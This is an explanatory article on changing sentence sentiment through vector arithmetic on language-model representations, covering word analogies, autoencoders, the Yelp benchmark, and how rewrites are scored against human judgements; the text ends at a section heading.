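# Changing the sentiment of a sentence by vector arithmetic on language-model representations

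## From word analogies to shifting the vector of a sentence (2013–2018)

Sentiment transfer is the task of rewriting a sentence to turn a negative opinion into a positive one, or the reverse, while keeping the rest of the sentence the same. For example, "The soup was cold" might become "the soup was delicious". Sentiment transfer is one case of attribute transfer, which changes a property of a sentence, such as sentiment, tense or formality, and is meant to preserve everything else, called the "content". One approach trains a network specifically to rewrite. Another uses a model that already turns sentences into vectors and vectors back into sentences. To make a negative sentence positive, this approach subtracts the average vector of some negative sentences from the average vector of some positive ones and adds the difference to the sentence's vector. The model then decodes the shifted vector,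 sometimes producing the same sentence with the opposite sentiment.

The idea comes from experiments on single words in 2013. Researchers later tried it on whole sentences, and then on the language model GPT-2 without changing its weights. They then tried it on the internal states of larger models during text generation, a method called activation steering.

A representation, also called a latent vector or code, is the list of numbers a model uses to encode a sentence. The encoder is the part of the network that maps text to a representation, and the decoder maps a representation back to text. An autoencoder is an encoder and a decoder trained together to reproduce the input sentence. The decoders in this literature write one word at a time. At each step, the network updates its hidden state, another list of numbers, and uses it to compute a probability for every possible next word. A plain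 language model works the same way but has no sentence vector, so it predicts each word only from the words so far.

### Word analogies and the exclusion rule

*Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described two small networks, now known as word2vec, that learn a vector for each word. One network predicts a word from its neighbours, and the other predicts the neighbours from the word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and the differences between vectors also reflect differences in meaning. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen", a result Mikolov had already reported with Yih and Zweig.

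To measure the effect, Mikolov and colleagues wrote a test of 19,544 questions, 8,869 about meaning (capitals, currencies, family terms) and 10,675 about grammar (plurals, comparatives, tenses). Every question has the form "a is to a* as b is to what?" The method computes

x = b + (a* − a)

and answers with the word whose vector makes the smallest angle with x. Only the exact expected word counts as correct. The best vectors, with 1,000 dimensions and six billion words of training text, got 65.6% of the questions right.

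The paper mentions in a parenthesis that the search skips the three words of the question. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, ran the search without that rule. The word nearest to x was then b, the word the arithmetic had started from, in 93% of cases, and a* in another 5%, so the sum alone hardly ever reached a new word. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that accuracy on the same test fell from 0.74 to 0.21 once the program could return an input word, with typical answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king".

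With the rule in force, some questions can be answered correctly without the offset. The plural of a noun is often the nearest neighbour of the singular, so Linzen could answer 70% of the plural questions by returning that neighbour. Even when the offset was reversed, so that it pointed away from the plural, 45% of the answers were correct. But the offset does help. Across all categories, the method scored 0.60 with the set of vectors that Linzen examined most closely, 0.36 more than the baseline without an offset.

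Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured how much more parallel the offsets are than chance. They compared the offsets of true pairs (France to Paris, China to Beijing) with those of shuffled pairs (France to Beijing, China to Paris). If the vectors encode "capital of" as a direction, the true offsets should be more parallel than the shuffled ones. A score of 1 means that similarity between offsets separates the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 is chance. For word2vec, grammatical inflection scored 0.851, word formation (usual to usually) 0.679, and world knowledge, including capitals, 0.559. The group containing synonyms and antonyms scored lowest, at 0.539.

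Their shuffling also showed that offsets between even unrelated groups of words tend to point the same way, because each group occupies its own region of the space. For the world-knowledge categories, the mean similarity between offsets was 0.198 for the real relations and 0.260 for pairs that Fournier and colleagues had built from mismatched categories. A consistent direction from one group of words to another is therefore weak evidence that the vectors encode any relation between the individual members.

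A common direction between the regions of negative and positive sentences is enough to move a sentence from one region to the other. Pairing, the stronger property, is needed to reach that particular sentence's positive counterpart, with the same soup and the same waiter. Word vectors barely show pairing for the group of relations that includes antonyms such as good and bad. A sentence encoder might do better, but the word results give no reason to expect it.

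Some of the analogy effect is still real, and *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) gives a decent explanation of it. The paper starts from a toy language in which each word is a list of yes/no attributes (royal or not, feminine or not), and each attribute independently affects which words appear near it. The probability that two words occur together is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm is a sum. Word vectors built from these logarithms are a constant plus a fixed contribution from each attribute. Switching one attribute therefore shifts every word's vector by the same amount, and the parallelogram holds exactly. The model also explains an odd earlier finding, that king − man + woman still gives queen after every word pair that exemplifies the relation is deleted from the corpus. The direction comes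 from the co-occurrence pattern of the whole vocabulary, and those pairs are a small part of it.

*Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It reports that retraining a set of word vectors to fit parallelograms more closely made them better at predicting how people and large language models complete analogies.

The theory assumes that an attribute's effect is independent of what else is in the word or sentence. Where this assumption fails, no single offset is right for every case.

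### The formula, and what averaging removes

An offset taken from one pair of words can include unrelated meanings. *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* (Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka, 2016) points out that Queen is also a band, so the difference between "king" and "queen" reflects music as well as gender. Mikolov and colleagues had already found that averaging ten example pairs instead of one raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Drozd and colleagues subtracted the mean vector of all the source words from the mean vector of all the target words. On the 2013 test, this raised word2vec's accuracy from 75.1% to 80.3% but did not help GloVe, another set of word vectors (79.6% to 79.1%). Averaging can reduce the noise in a direction that the pairs share, but it can't create a shared direction, so the gain on a harder test depended on the relation. For word2vec, accuracy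 rose from 61.0% to 69.8% on inflection, but only from 9.1% to 9.6% on the group with synonyms and antonyms.

Averaging the differences also removes the need for matched pairs, which matters more for sentences than for words. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so one set of negative sentences and one set of positive sentences are enough.

For a sentence with representation z, the recipe is

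z′ = z + λ (mean of target exemplars − mean of source exemplars)

followed by decoding z′ into text. The exemplars are the labelled sentences in the two piles, often about 100 in each. The difference of means is the offset vector. The strength λ says how far to go along it; other names for it are k and the delta scale.

To see why the average should isolate the attribute, suppose that every representation is a content part plus an attribute part, and that the attribute part is the same vector p for all positive sentences and the same vector n for all negative ones. The offset vector is then

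(p − n) + (mean content of positive exemplars − mean content of negative exemplars).

The first bracket is what we want, and the second is an error. If both piles come from the same mix of topics, lengths and constructions, the error shrinks as the piles grow. With N sentences in each pile and a spread of σ in some coordinate, the typical error in that coordinate is σ√(2/N), or 0.14σ for N = 100. These errors add up over coordinates. In a space of 300 dimensions with the same spread in each, the total error has a typical length of about 2.4σ, which could easily be as large as the first bracket if sentiment occupies only a few of the 300 dimensions.

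More exemplars fix that, but they don't fix a difference in the mix of topics. If the complaints in the sample are mostly about waiters and the praise is mostly about food, the second bracket converges to the difference between waiters and food, however many reviews one adds. More exemplars also don't help if the assumption of a fixed attribute part is wrong. For example, "cold" is a complaint about soup but a compliment to beer, so an average over both cases fits neither very well.

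A two-dimensional example makes the first of these failures concrete. Let the first coordinate measure sentiment and the second measure how much a sentence is about the service, as opposed to the food. The positive exemplars average (2, 1) and the negative ones (−1, 1.5). The offset vector is

(2, 1) − (−1, 1.5) = (3, −0.5).

Take a negative sentence at (−1.2, 0.4), say "the soup was cold and the waiter shrugged".

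| Strength λ | Shifted vector |
|---|---|
| 0 | (−1.2, 0.4) |
| 0.5 | (0.3, 0.15) |
| 1 | (1.8, −0.1) |
| 2 | (4.8, −0.6) |

At λ = 1 the sentiment coordinate becomes 1.8, close to the positive average of 2, as intended. The second coordinate also moves, from 0.4 to −0.1, but only because the negative examples happened to mention service more often. The decoder may well produce "the soup was delicious" and leave out the waiter. If the two sets of examples had matched in topic, the offset would have been (3, 0) and the result (1.8, 0.4). At λ = 2 the topic error doubles, and the sentiment coordinate goes far past the positive average, into a part of the space where the decoder may not have been trained on any sentences.

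Word analogies and sentence shifts also differ in how they produce an answer. The word method picks its answer from a list and can exclude the question words. *Sentence Analogies* (2020), which poses analogies between whole sentences, can do the same, and it scores its methods both with and without the exclusion. A decoder has no list from which to exclude the original sentence. If the offset is too weak to leave the neighbourhood of z, the decoder returns the original sentence, still negative. Shifting and decoding therefore resembles the harder version of the word test, without the exclusion, in which the score for word vectors fell from 0.74 to 0.21.

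### How many labels "unsupervised" allows

Papers on attribute transfer use the word "unsupervised" for quite different amounts of labelling. There are four situations.

| Supervision | Labels while the model trains | Labels when someone uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Paired rewrites | each sentence comes with a rewritten version of itself | none |
| Labelled non-parallel data | each sentence has a sentiment label, but no partner | none, beyond the choice of target |
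| Labels for exemplars only | none, only raw text | a few labelled sentences per class |
| No labels at all | none | none |

A system can be trained on paired rewrites, as translation systems are, but these are expensive because people have to write them. Sentiment labels are far cheaper, since review sites supply star ratings with their text. Many authors call training with labels alone unsupervised, because the model never sees a correct rewrite. Most vector arithmetic described as unsupervised belongs in the row "labels for exemplars only". The model trains on raw text, and the labels are used only afterwards, to sort example sentences into positive and negative piles. A method with no labels at all would have to find a direction in the representation space, and a person would then have to discover that it corresponds to sentiment.

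If a researcher tries several values of the strength λ and keeps the one whose outputs a sentiment classifier scores highest, the result depends indirectly on the labels used to train that classifier.

### From faces to sentences

Averaged offsets worked on pictures before they worked on sentences. The best-known example is the "smile vector", the mean representation of smiling faces minus the mean representation of unsmiling ones. Adding it to the representation of a new face and decoding the result produces a picture of that face smiling. *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2018) cites a similar example from Radford, Metz and Chintala, in which adding the difference between men with glasses and men without to a woman without glasses produces a picture of a woman with glasses.

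Text is harder for a plain reason. A face slightly off the right spot in the space is a slightly blurred face. A sentence slightly off the right spot has a wrong word in it, or isn't a sentence. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, showed how bad this can get in an ordinary autoencoder. They encoded two sentences as z₁ and z₂ and decoded points on the line between them,

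z(t) = z₁ + t (z₂ − z₁), for t from 0 to 1,

which is the same operation as the shift above, with single sentences in place of the two means. On the way from "i went to the store to buy some groceries" to "horses are my favorite animal" the decoder wrote "horses are to buy any groceries". The autoencoder had learned to store its training sentences at isolated points, and the space in between meant nothing to the decoder.

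Their remedy was the variational autoencoder (VAE), which already worked for images. The encoder of a VAE outputs a small cloud of vectors for each sentence x, a distribution q(z|x), and the decoder has to reconstruct the sentence from a random point in that cloud. Training maximises

(expected log-probability of x given z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far this sentence's cloud departs from a fixed bell-shaped distribution p(z) that is the same for all sentences. The penalty pushes the clouds together until they fill the space, so that a point between two sentences should also decode into something sensible. It did on a path from "i want to talk to you" through "i want to be with you" to "she did n't want to be with him", where every sentence was grammatical. But a negation appeared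 halfway, so the content can change even when the path is smooth and the sentences are grammatical.

The obvious way of training a sentence VAE fails. In nearly every run that Bowman and colleagues tried without special measures, the penalty term went to zero. This can happen only if the encoder outputs the same distribution for every sentence, which means z carries no information about the sentence. The decoder then works as a plain language model, without using z, a failure usually called posterior collapse. Vector arithmetic can't change the sentiment of such a model's output, because adding any offset to z leaves the distribution of output sentences the same.

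This happens because the decoder can predict the sentence too well without z. During training, it is given the correct previous words and has to predict only the next one, and the previous words are usually enough for a fair prediction. Using z increases the penalty, and early in training z is mostly noise. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) makes the general point that when a model can reconstruct x without z, the training objective favors making q(z|x) equal to p(z). Image VAEs avoided this problem because their decoders predicted each pixel separately, without access to the other pixels, so the information had to come from z.

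Bowman and colleagues used two countermeasures. The first was to multiply the penalty by a weight that rises slowly from zero to one, so that the encoder learns to put useful information in z before the penalty takes full effect. The second, word dropout, replaces some of the previous words with a blank while the decoder trains, which makes the next word harder to guess from context and z more useful. The effect was modest. On the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus for testing language models, the VAE ended with a total loss of 101 (lower is better), of which the penalty made up 2, against 100 for a plain language model with no vector. When they hid all the previous words, the penalty term rose to 15, and the VAE's loss was 125, against 135 for a language model with the same restriction. But when the decoder trained this way was given random vectors, it produced text like "i i hear some of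 of of". Making the decoder rely more on the vector thus made its sentences less fluent, and a compromise was needed.

To improve this trade-off, researchers later tried weaker decoders, extra training objectives that force the model to use z, and a threshold below which the penalty does not count. According to *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023), a 2019 comparison found that combining the slowly rising weight with this threshold was the most effective fix.

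Even a VAE that has not collapsed may keep little of the content that attribute transfer has to preserve. When Bowman and colleagues encoded "we looked out at the setting sun" and decoded it with no shift, they got "they were laughing at the same time". The vector seemed to hold the number of words, their parts of speech and something of the topic, and long sentences were reconstructed less faithfully than short ones. A model that cannot reproduce a sentence at λ = 0 is unlikely to preserve its content at λ = 1. They also found that sentences with similar syntax and opposite sentiment, such as "the pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile", can have similar vectors. This suggests that the sentiment difference is small compared with everything else in the vector. It could still be consistent enough to give a sentiment direction, but the averaging error described in the previous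 section would matter more.

### ARAE: changing subjects, verbs and modifiers

Zhao and colleagues reported that neither a recurrent VAE nor a related model with a fixed bell-shaped prior learned meaningful representations in their experiments. Their adversarially regularised autoencoder (ARAE) does not use a fixed prior. Its encoder maps each sentence to a single point. A second network, the generator, learns to turn random noise into vectors that resemble encoded sentences, and a third, the critic, learns to tell the two kinds of vector apart. Training alternates between three steps: improving the encoder and decoder's reconstruction of sentences, improving the critic, and adjusting the encoder and generator to make the two kinds of vector harder to tell apart. Because the generator is a simple network with a simple input, the encoder has to arrange sentences in a way the generator can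 reproduce, which smooths the space.

They then tried offset vectors on the model, which they had trained on short sentences from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, most of which describe everyday scenes. They generated a million sentences with it and used a parser to find each sentence's main verb, subject and modifier. To change "sleeping" into "walking", they subtracted the mean vector of all the other sentences with "sleeping" as main verb and added the mean vector of those with "walking". They sampled 100 sentences from the shifted vector and counted a match if at least one showed the change. For the matches, they also computed precision, the average share of words that the new sentence had in common with the original.

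Of the six target words they report, "man" did best, with matches for 92% of the sentences and a precision of about 80%. "Several" did worst, at 70% and 67%. The other four ("walking", "standing", "dog" and "two") had match rates between 85% and 89% and precision between 74% and just under 80%.

The match figures are less impressive than they look, because a sentence counts as a match if only one of its 100 samples contains the change. If each sample had an independent 1.9% chance of containing it, 85% of the sentences would match. The true success rate per sample could be much higher, but it can't be determined from these figures. The model also generated the sentences itself. In the formula that Zhao and colleagues print, the shifted vector goes through the generator before it reaches the decoder, so the experiment seems to have skipped encoding a human-written sentence, the step where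 the VAE lost the setting sun.

The successful examples in the paper show content leaking, much as in the toy calculation. The edit that changed a boy into a man also changed "his skateboard" into "his horse". When "walking" replaced "sleeping", the balloons in the sentence became dogs, presumably because people walking in this corpus often have a dog with them, so the mean vector for "walking" partly encodes dogs. Still, most of the words stayed the same, and a simple difference of averages pushed a sentence decoder towards a chosen verb or subject. The labels came from an automatic parser, and the method needed no training for this task.

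None of these experiments involved sentiment. To change sentiment, Zhao and colleagues used Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. They trained the encoder against a classifier to remove sentiment from the representation, and gave the model two decoders, one that writes only positive sentences and one that writes only negative ones.

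## The Yelp sentiment test and how a rewrite is scored (from 2017)

Testing an offset vector requires sentences of known sentiment and a way to judge the rewrites. In *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017) assembled the sentences that most later papers use. They also trained a model specifically for the task, and other researchers later compared vector arithmetic with it.

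The sentences come from restaurant reviews on Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses from one to five stars. Reviews with more than three stars count as positive and those with fewer than three as negative. Because each rating applies to a whole review, Shen and colleagues gave every sentence the label of its review. A neutral remark such as "we sat by the window" is therefore labeled negative if it appears in a negative review. They called this an oversimplification, and dropped reviews of more than ten sentences because long reviews contain more neutral remarks. They also dropped sentences of more than 15 words and replaced rare words with a placeholder, which left a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

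According to *Educating Text Autoencoders* (Shen, Mueller and colleagues, 2020), the usual split has 444,000 sentences for training, 63,000 for development and 127,000 for testing. About 60% are positive. The sentences aren't paired with rewrites. *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* (2018) used a smaller test set of 500 positive and 500 negative sentences, each with one human rewrite. *A Dual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2019) added three more rewrites per sentence because a single reference made automatic scoring less reliable.

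The short sentences make this a fairly gentle test for autoencoders, which Bowman and colleagues had found to reconstruct long sentences less faithfully.

### The cross-aligned autoencoder

Shen and colleagues train their system on sentences labelled by sentiment, without any examples of correct rewrites. An encoder E reads a sentence and its label and outputs a vector z, which should hold the content but not the sentiment. A generator G takes z and a label and writes a sentence. G should reproduce the input when given the original label, and write the same content with the opposite sentiment when given the opposite label.

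To get around this, Shen and colleagues assume that positive and negative reviews discuss the same things in the same proportions. Negative sentences rewritten as positive should then resemble real positive sentences as a group.

1. E encodes a batch of negative sentences and a batch of positive ones.
2. G reconstructs each sentence from z and the true label, with the correct previous words as input. The reconstruction loss is low when G gives the correct words a high probability.
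3. G writes each sentence again from the same z and the opposite label. There are no correct words this time, so its input is its own previous predictions. These stay in the form of probabilities over the vocabulary, because the training signal can't pass back through a choice of a single word.
4. Two further networks, the discriminators, receive G's hidden states. One learns to tell real positive sentences (step 2) from converted negative ones (step 3). The other does the same for negative sentences.
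5. E and G adjust to lower the quantity

L = L_rec − w (L_pos + L_neg),

where L_rec is the reconstruction loss, L_pos and L_neg are the losses of the two discriminators, and w is a weight, set to 1. The minus sign means that E and G gain when the discriminators fail.

To rewrite a sentence, one encodes it with its own label and decodes it with the opposite one.

A simpler version had a single discriminator that compared only the vectors z. A sentiment classifier assigned 48.3% of its rewrites to the target sentiment, compared with 78.4% for the full system and 23.2% for a VAE. Shen and colleagues attribute the simpler version's lower score to a small mismatch in z that grows as G writes each word, and say that comparing the hidden states at every word limits this growth.

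Making two groups of sentences look alike overall doesn't determine which sentence in one belongs with which in the other. Word analogies had the same pairing problem. Shen and colleagues give the example of contents that form a round, bell-shaped cloud, which a change of style rotates. The rotated cloud looks exactly like the original, so unpaired data can't reveal the rotation. They argue that a mixture of bell-shaped clouds with different shapes avoids this, but their proof overlooks a symmetry. If all the clouds share a centre, moving every point to the opposite side of it leaves the mixture unchanged. With real reviews, we have to hope that the content is irregular enough for only the right pairing to fit well.

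The system sometimes changed only the sentiment, as when it turned "consistently slow" into "consistently fast". In other cases it changed the subject matter too. It turned "i love the ladies here!" into "i hate the doctor here!", which correctly reverses the sentiment but replaces the ladies with a doctor.

### Three automatic scores

*Transfer accuracy* is the share of rewrites that a classifier assigns to the target sentiment. Shen and colleagues' classifier got 97.4% of real Yelp sentences right. Classification is slightly less reliable on rewrites. In *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer*, Pang and Gimpel (2018) found that their classifier agreed with people on 94 of 100 rewrites.

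*BLEU* comes from machine translation and measures how many word sequences two texts share. For a single sentence it is

BLEU = b × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the rewrite that also occur in the comparison text, and b lowers the score of a rewrite that is too short. Papers usually multiply the result by 100. If the comparison text is the input sentence, the score is called self-BLEU and serves as a proxy for preserved content. If it is a human rewrite, BLEU is meant to reflect sentiment and content together.

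An ideal rewrite of "i had a bland soup for lunch today" is "i had a lovely soup for lunch today". The two sentences share seven of their eight words, five of seven pairs of consecutive words, three of six triples and one of five sequences of four. The product of these fractions is 0.0625, and its fourth root is 0.5, so the rewrite has a self-BLEU of 50. The output "i had a bland salad for lunch today" also scores 50, although it keeps the complaint and changes the dish.

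*Perplexity* stands in for fluency. It comes from the probabilities that a language model gives to the words of a text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log probability per word).

A perplexity of 40 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 40 equally likely words. Lower perplexity is supposed to be better. The language model that Pang and Gimpel trained on Yelp had a perplexity of 27.4 on real Yelp sentences.

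Shen and colleagues (2020) later measured a transfer accuracy of 81.7%, a self-BLEU of 12.4 and a perplexity of 38.4 for the cross-aligned autoencoder. Its rewrites usually had the right sentiment but kept few of the original word sequences.

In the original paper, human raters found the right sentiment in 62.6% of rewrites and gave fluency an average of 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 4. They judged 41.5% of the rewrites successful overall, although the system's classifier accuracy was around 80%. An earlier system, by Hu and colleagues, scored higher on classifier accuracy (83.5%), human-rated sentiment (70.8%) and fluency (3.2), but its overall success rate was 41.0%. According to Shen and colleagues, it often changed the sentiment by writing a new sentence that had little overlap with the original.

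### How to get a good score without rewriting anything

Suppose the task is to make positive sentences negative. One program copies its input. Another always outputs "the food was terrible". A third picks one of these two methods at random for each sentence. The last row of the table shows a system that changes exactly the right word every time, as in the soup example.

| Program | Accuracy | Self-BLEU | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Average of per-sentence products |
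|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Always "the food was terrible" | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Either trick, half the time each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Changes the right word | 100 | 50 | 75 | 71 | 50 |

(The numbers are rounded. A classifier makes a few mistakes even on copies, and "the food was" does occur in some reviews.)

The arithmetic mean gives both tricks 50. The geometric mean, the square root of the product, gives both 0 but still gives the mixture a score above 0. Multiplying accuracy and overlap for each sentence before averaging gives the mixture 0 too, because no single output has both the right sentiment and the right content.

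Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, tried such a mixture on formality transfer, with random sentences from the target style in place of the fixed answer. The mixture got 58.9 on the geometric mean of accuracy, similarity and fluency over the whole test set, slightly more than two published systems, which got 58.7 and 58.5. When they instead multiplied the three scores for each sentence, the mixture fell to 7.3, and the two systems got 20.0 and 18.6. Only three of the 23 earlier papers they surveyed had combined the scores for each sentence.

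Low perplexity doesn't rule out either trick, since copies are as fluent as the originals and "the food was terrible" is good English. Even nonsense like "not good not good not good not good" can have low perplexity, because a language model can give each repetition a higher probability than the last. Pang and Gimpel therefore penalised abnormally low values in their combined score. For autoencoders that produce sentences from random vectors, Shen and colleagues (2020) also measure reverse perplexity by training a language model on the generated sentences and testing it on real ones. If the generator keeps repeating a few sentences, that language model does badly on real text.

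Copying the input also wins on BLEU against human rewrites. Pang and Gimpel scored the 1,000 test sentences, unchanged, against the human rewrites and got a BLEU of 31.4 with a transfer accuracy of 2.4%. The best BLEU among the systems they compared was 22.5. Copying scores well because people often change very little. Examples in *Generic resources are what you need* (2021) include a complaint that things at Joe's had "just gotten worse and worse", which two of the four human writers changed only to "gotten better and better". When people do rephrase, BLEU misses the agreement between them. For a complaint about an inconsiderate pharmacy, one writer offered "this pharmacy is really considerate" and another "the pharmacy was so considerate of me". Both are good answers, but they share no sequence of four words, so by the formula above their BLEU against each other is zero.

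Tikhonov, Shibaev and colleagues (2019) showed in *Style Transfer for Texts* that automatic metrics can fail to detect a small amount of cheating. They took the outputs that a classifier assigned the wrong sentiment and replaced each with another output from the same batch, choosing the one with the right sentiment that overlapped most with the input. Accuracy rose to 100%, self-BLEU stayed within its normal range of variation, and BLEU against human rewrites went up, even though the replacements were generated from other sentences.

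Tikhonov and colleagues retrained several systems from scratch five times each. Between runs of the same system, accuracy varied by up to 5 percentage points and BLEU by up to 8 points. Many published differences are smaller than this.

### Why one point is not enough

A method can usually gain accuracy by preserving less content, or the reverse. With offset vectors, λ controls this trade-off. In the 2020 tests by Shen and colleagues, for example, doubling λ raised one autoencoder's accuracy from 36% to 92% and cut its self-BLEU from 41 to 7. Trained systems have similar settings, such as the weight on the discriminators, and the length of training also matters. Pang and Gimpel tested the cross-aligned autoencoder at different points in training. After half a pass through the data, its accuracy was 87%, with outputs like "the food is the best and the food is the". After seven and a half passes,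 the outputs were closer to their inputs, but accuracy had fallen to 58%. Reporting only accuracy would therefore have made the earlier, worse system look better.

Suppose a trained system has an accuracy of 80% and a self-BLEU of 15, while an offset vector at λ = 1 has an accuracy of 40% and a self-BLEU of 45. We can't tell from these scores which method is better. For a fair comparison, we can raise λ until the offset vector also reaches 80% accuracy. If its self-BLEU is still above 15, it keeps more of the sentence than the trained system does at the same accuracy. A curve over many values of λ lets a reader make this comparison at any accuracy and see whether perplexity rises sharply before the sentiment changes.

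Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) recommend this kind of comparison in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text*. They ran three systems, including the cross-aligned autoencoder and the ARAE, at several settings each and found a trade-off in all three. Pang and Gimpel used a simpler method, comparing variants of their system at nearly equal accuracy, about 81%. Because results vary between training runs, each curve should be a band, and overlapping bands don't establish which system is better.

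### Is sentiment a style?

Many of these papers call the task "style transfer", and some researchers object. Mukherjee and Dušek's *Text Style Transfer* (2024) cites a linguistic definition of style as the manner in which meaning is expressed. Politeness is a style by that definition, because "Shut up!" and "Please be quiet" make the same request. But changing "The food is tasteless" to "The food is delicious", another of the paper's examples, changes what the sentence claims about the food.

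Krishna and colleagues argue that a style rewrite should be a paraphrase of its input, and that changing sentiment is "attribute transfer", a different task with fewer practical uses. They therefore left sentiment out of their experiments. Tikhonov and colleagues note that most papers treat sentiment as style despite such concerns. Sentiment does count as style under the definition that Mukherjee and Dušek describe as usual in this field, which is based on the data and treats any property that distinguishes one labelled collection of texts from another as a style. The hierarchy of styles in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) includes attributes that can't change without a substantial loss of content, marked with an asterisk.

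Krishna and colleagues are right that changing sentiment shouldn't be called "style transfer", because it changes the meaning. Sentiment is still useful for testing vector arithmetic, where the test is whether one property can change while the others stay the same, and that property may well be part of the meaning. But success can't be defined as similarity to the input, because a rewrite with a perfect similarity score, which could be a perfect paraphrase, would have failed to change the sentiment. "Preserved content" has to mean everything that should stay the same given the intended change.

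Mir and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the labelled sentences, collected the words that most influenced its decisions (such as "horrible" and "marvelous"), and replaced them with a placeholder in both the input and the rewrite, so that the remaining words could be compared without a penalty for the intended change. Masking also raised human raters' agreement on how well a rewrite preserved content from 0.17 to 0.30, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That is still low, so even human scores for content are noisy. Raters agreed more about naturalness when asked which of two sentences seemed more natural (0.53) than when asked to grade sentences (at most 0.31).

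A list of words can't capture sentiment that lies in a whole phrase. One Yelp sentence praises a small place where "they make you feel right at home", and a human writer replaced "right at home" with "like a stranger", though none of those words is negative in itself. Pang and Gimpel add that masking works on Yelp but not on their collection of literature, where the words that identify a style often also carry the content.

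### Checking the scores against people (2025)

Two studies from 2025 measured the Pearson correlation between the automatic scores and human ratings. The correlation is 1 if a score rises exactly in line with the ratings, 0 if there is no linear relation, and negative if the score tends to fall as the ratings rise.

Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation*, used rated outputs from GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Mistral and older fine-tuned models. The models had changed the sentiment of text in English, Hindi and Bengali, and removed toxic language in English and Hindi. The researchers tested the traditional scores, newer ones from other areas of language processing, and two language models instructed to grade the outputs, GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

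Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, concentrated on content. They suspected that existing collections of rated outputs make similarity scores look more reliable than they are, because a bad rewrite in those collections usually also looks very different from its input. They therefore built a test set of 500 samples, with two rewrites of each source sentence. One keeps the content but changes the style strongly and uses quite different words. The other stays close to the original wording but contains a deliberate error. In one example, the error adds "the Brazilian first lady" to a headline about a lunch between the presidents of China and Brazil. Three people rated each sample.

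The table gives correlations with human ratings of content for English sentiment transfer. "Older Yelp outputs" are the rewrites that Mir and colleagues collected from systems from 2017 and 2018.

| Content score | Recent outputs (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Older Yelp outputs (Pauli and colleagues) | Deliberate errors (Pauli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | 0.24 | 0.50 | −0.82 |
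| Cosine similarity of sentence vectors | 0.54 | 0.51 | −0.50 |
| BERTScore (compares vectors of words in context) | 0.50 | 0.53 | −0.38 |
| Language model as judge | 0.42 (GPT-4) | 0.36 (Llama 3 70B) | 0.80 (Llama 3 70B) |

On ordinary outputs, the judges were no better than cosine similarity, and on the older ones Llama 3 was worse than self-BLEU. On the set with deliberate errors, only the judge in this table still agreed with people. Pauli and colleagues designed that set to separate similar wording from preserved content, and its sentiment part has only 50 samples, based on news headlines, so the figure of −0.82 does not mean that self-BLEU usually ranks rewrites backwards. But vector arithmetic does make errors of this kind. In the ARAE experiment, a skateboard became a horse, and self-BLEU would have counted that like any other changed word.

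In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people on sentiment and fluency better than the traditional scores did. For English sentiment transfer, the correlation with human ratings of the sentiment change was 0.92 for GPT-4, 0.51 for classifier accuracy and only 0.16 for the small Llama. For fluency, the correlation was 0.43 for GPT-4 and 0.13 for GPT-2's perplexity. Pang and Gimpel had found a much stronger relation between perplexity and fluency on Yelp in 2018, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The difference is probably because systems in 2018 often wrote broken sentences, which perplexity detects easily, while GPT-3.5 rarely writes them. Perplexity is much less useful for ranking sentences that are all grammatical.

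An overall score combining the best traditional measures of sentiment, content and fluency had a correlation of 0.32 with the overall human score. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared only the rankings, the correlation dropped to 0.02. A single overall grade from GPT-4 had a correlation of 0.73. Combinations of several newer measures reached 0.68, but Mukherjee and colleagues had chosen and weighted those measures using the same human ratings, so that figure is an upper limit.

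Pauli and colleagues conclude that a content score must take the requested change into account, and that the best judge they tested is a large language model given a description of that change. They also propose a method that needs less computation, which checks whether each word of the output is likely as part of a requested rewrite, a paraphrase or a repetition of the source. Its correlation was 0.57 over the whole test set but only 0.09 on sentiment, so it cannot replace the language-model judge for sentiment. Mukherjee and colleagues also favour newer measures and language-model judges, but warn that the choice of model matters. The small Llama's overall grades for English sentiment transfer had a correlation of only 0.08 with people's. They also note that commercial models change over time, which makes results hard to reproduce. Judges with public weights avoid that problem, including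 Llama 3 70B, which did so well on the deliberate errors.

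## Why shifted vectors decoded badly, and autoencoders trained to fix it (2019–2022)

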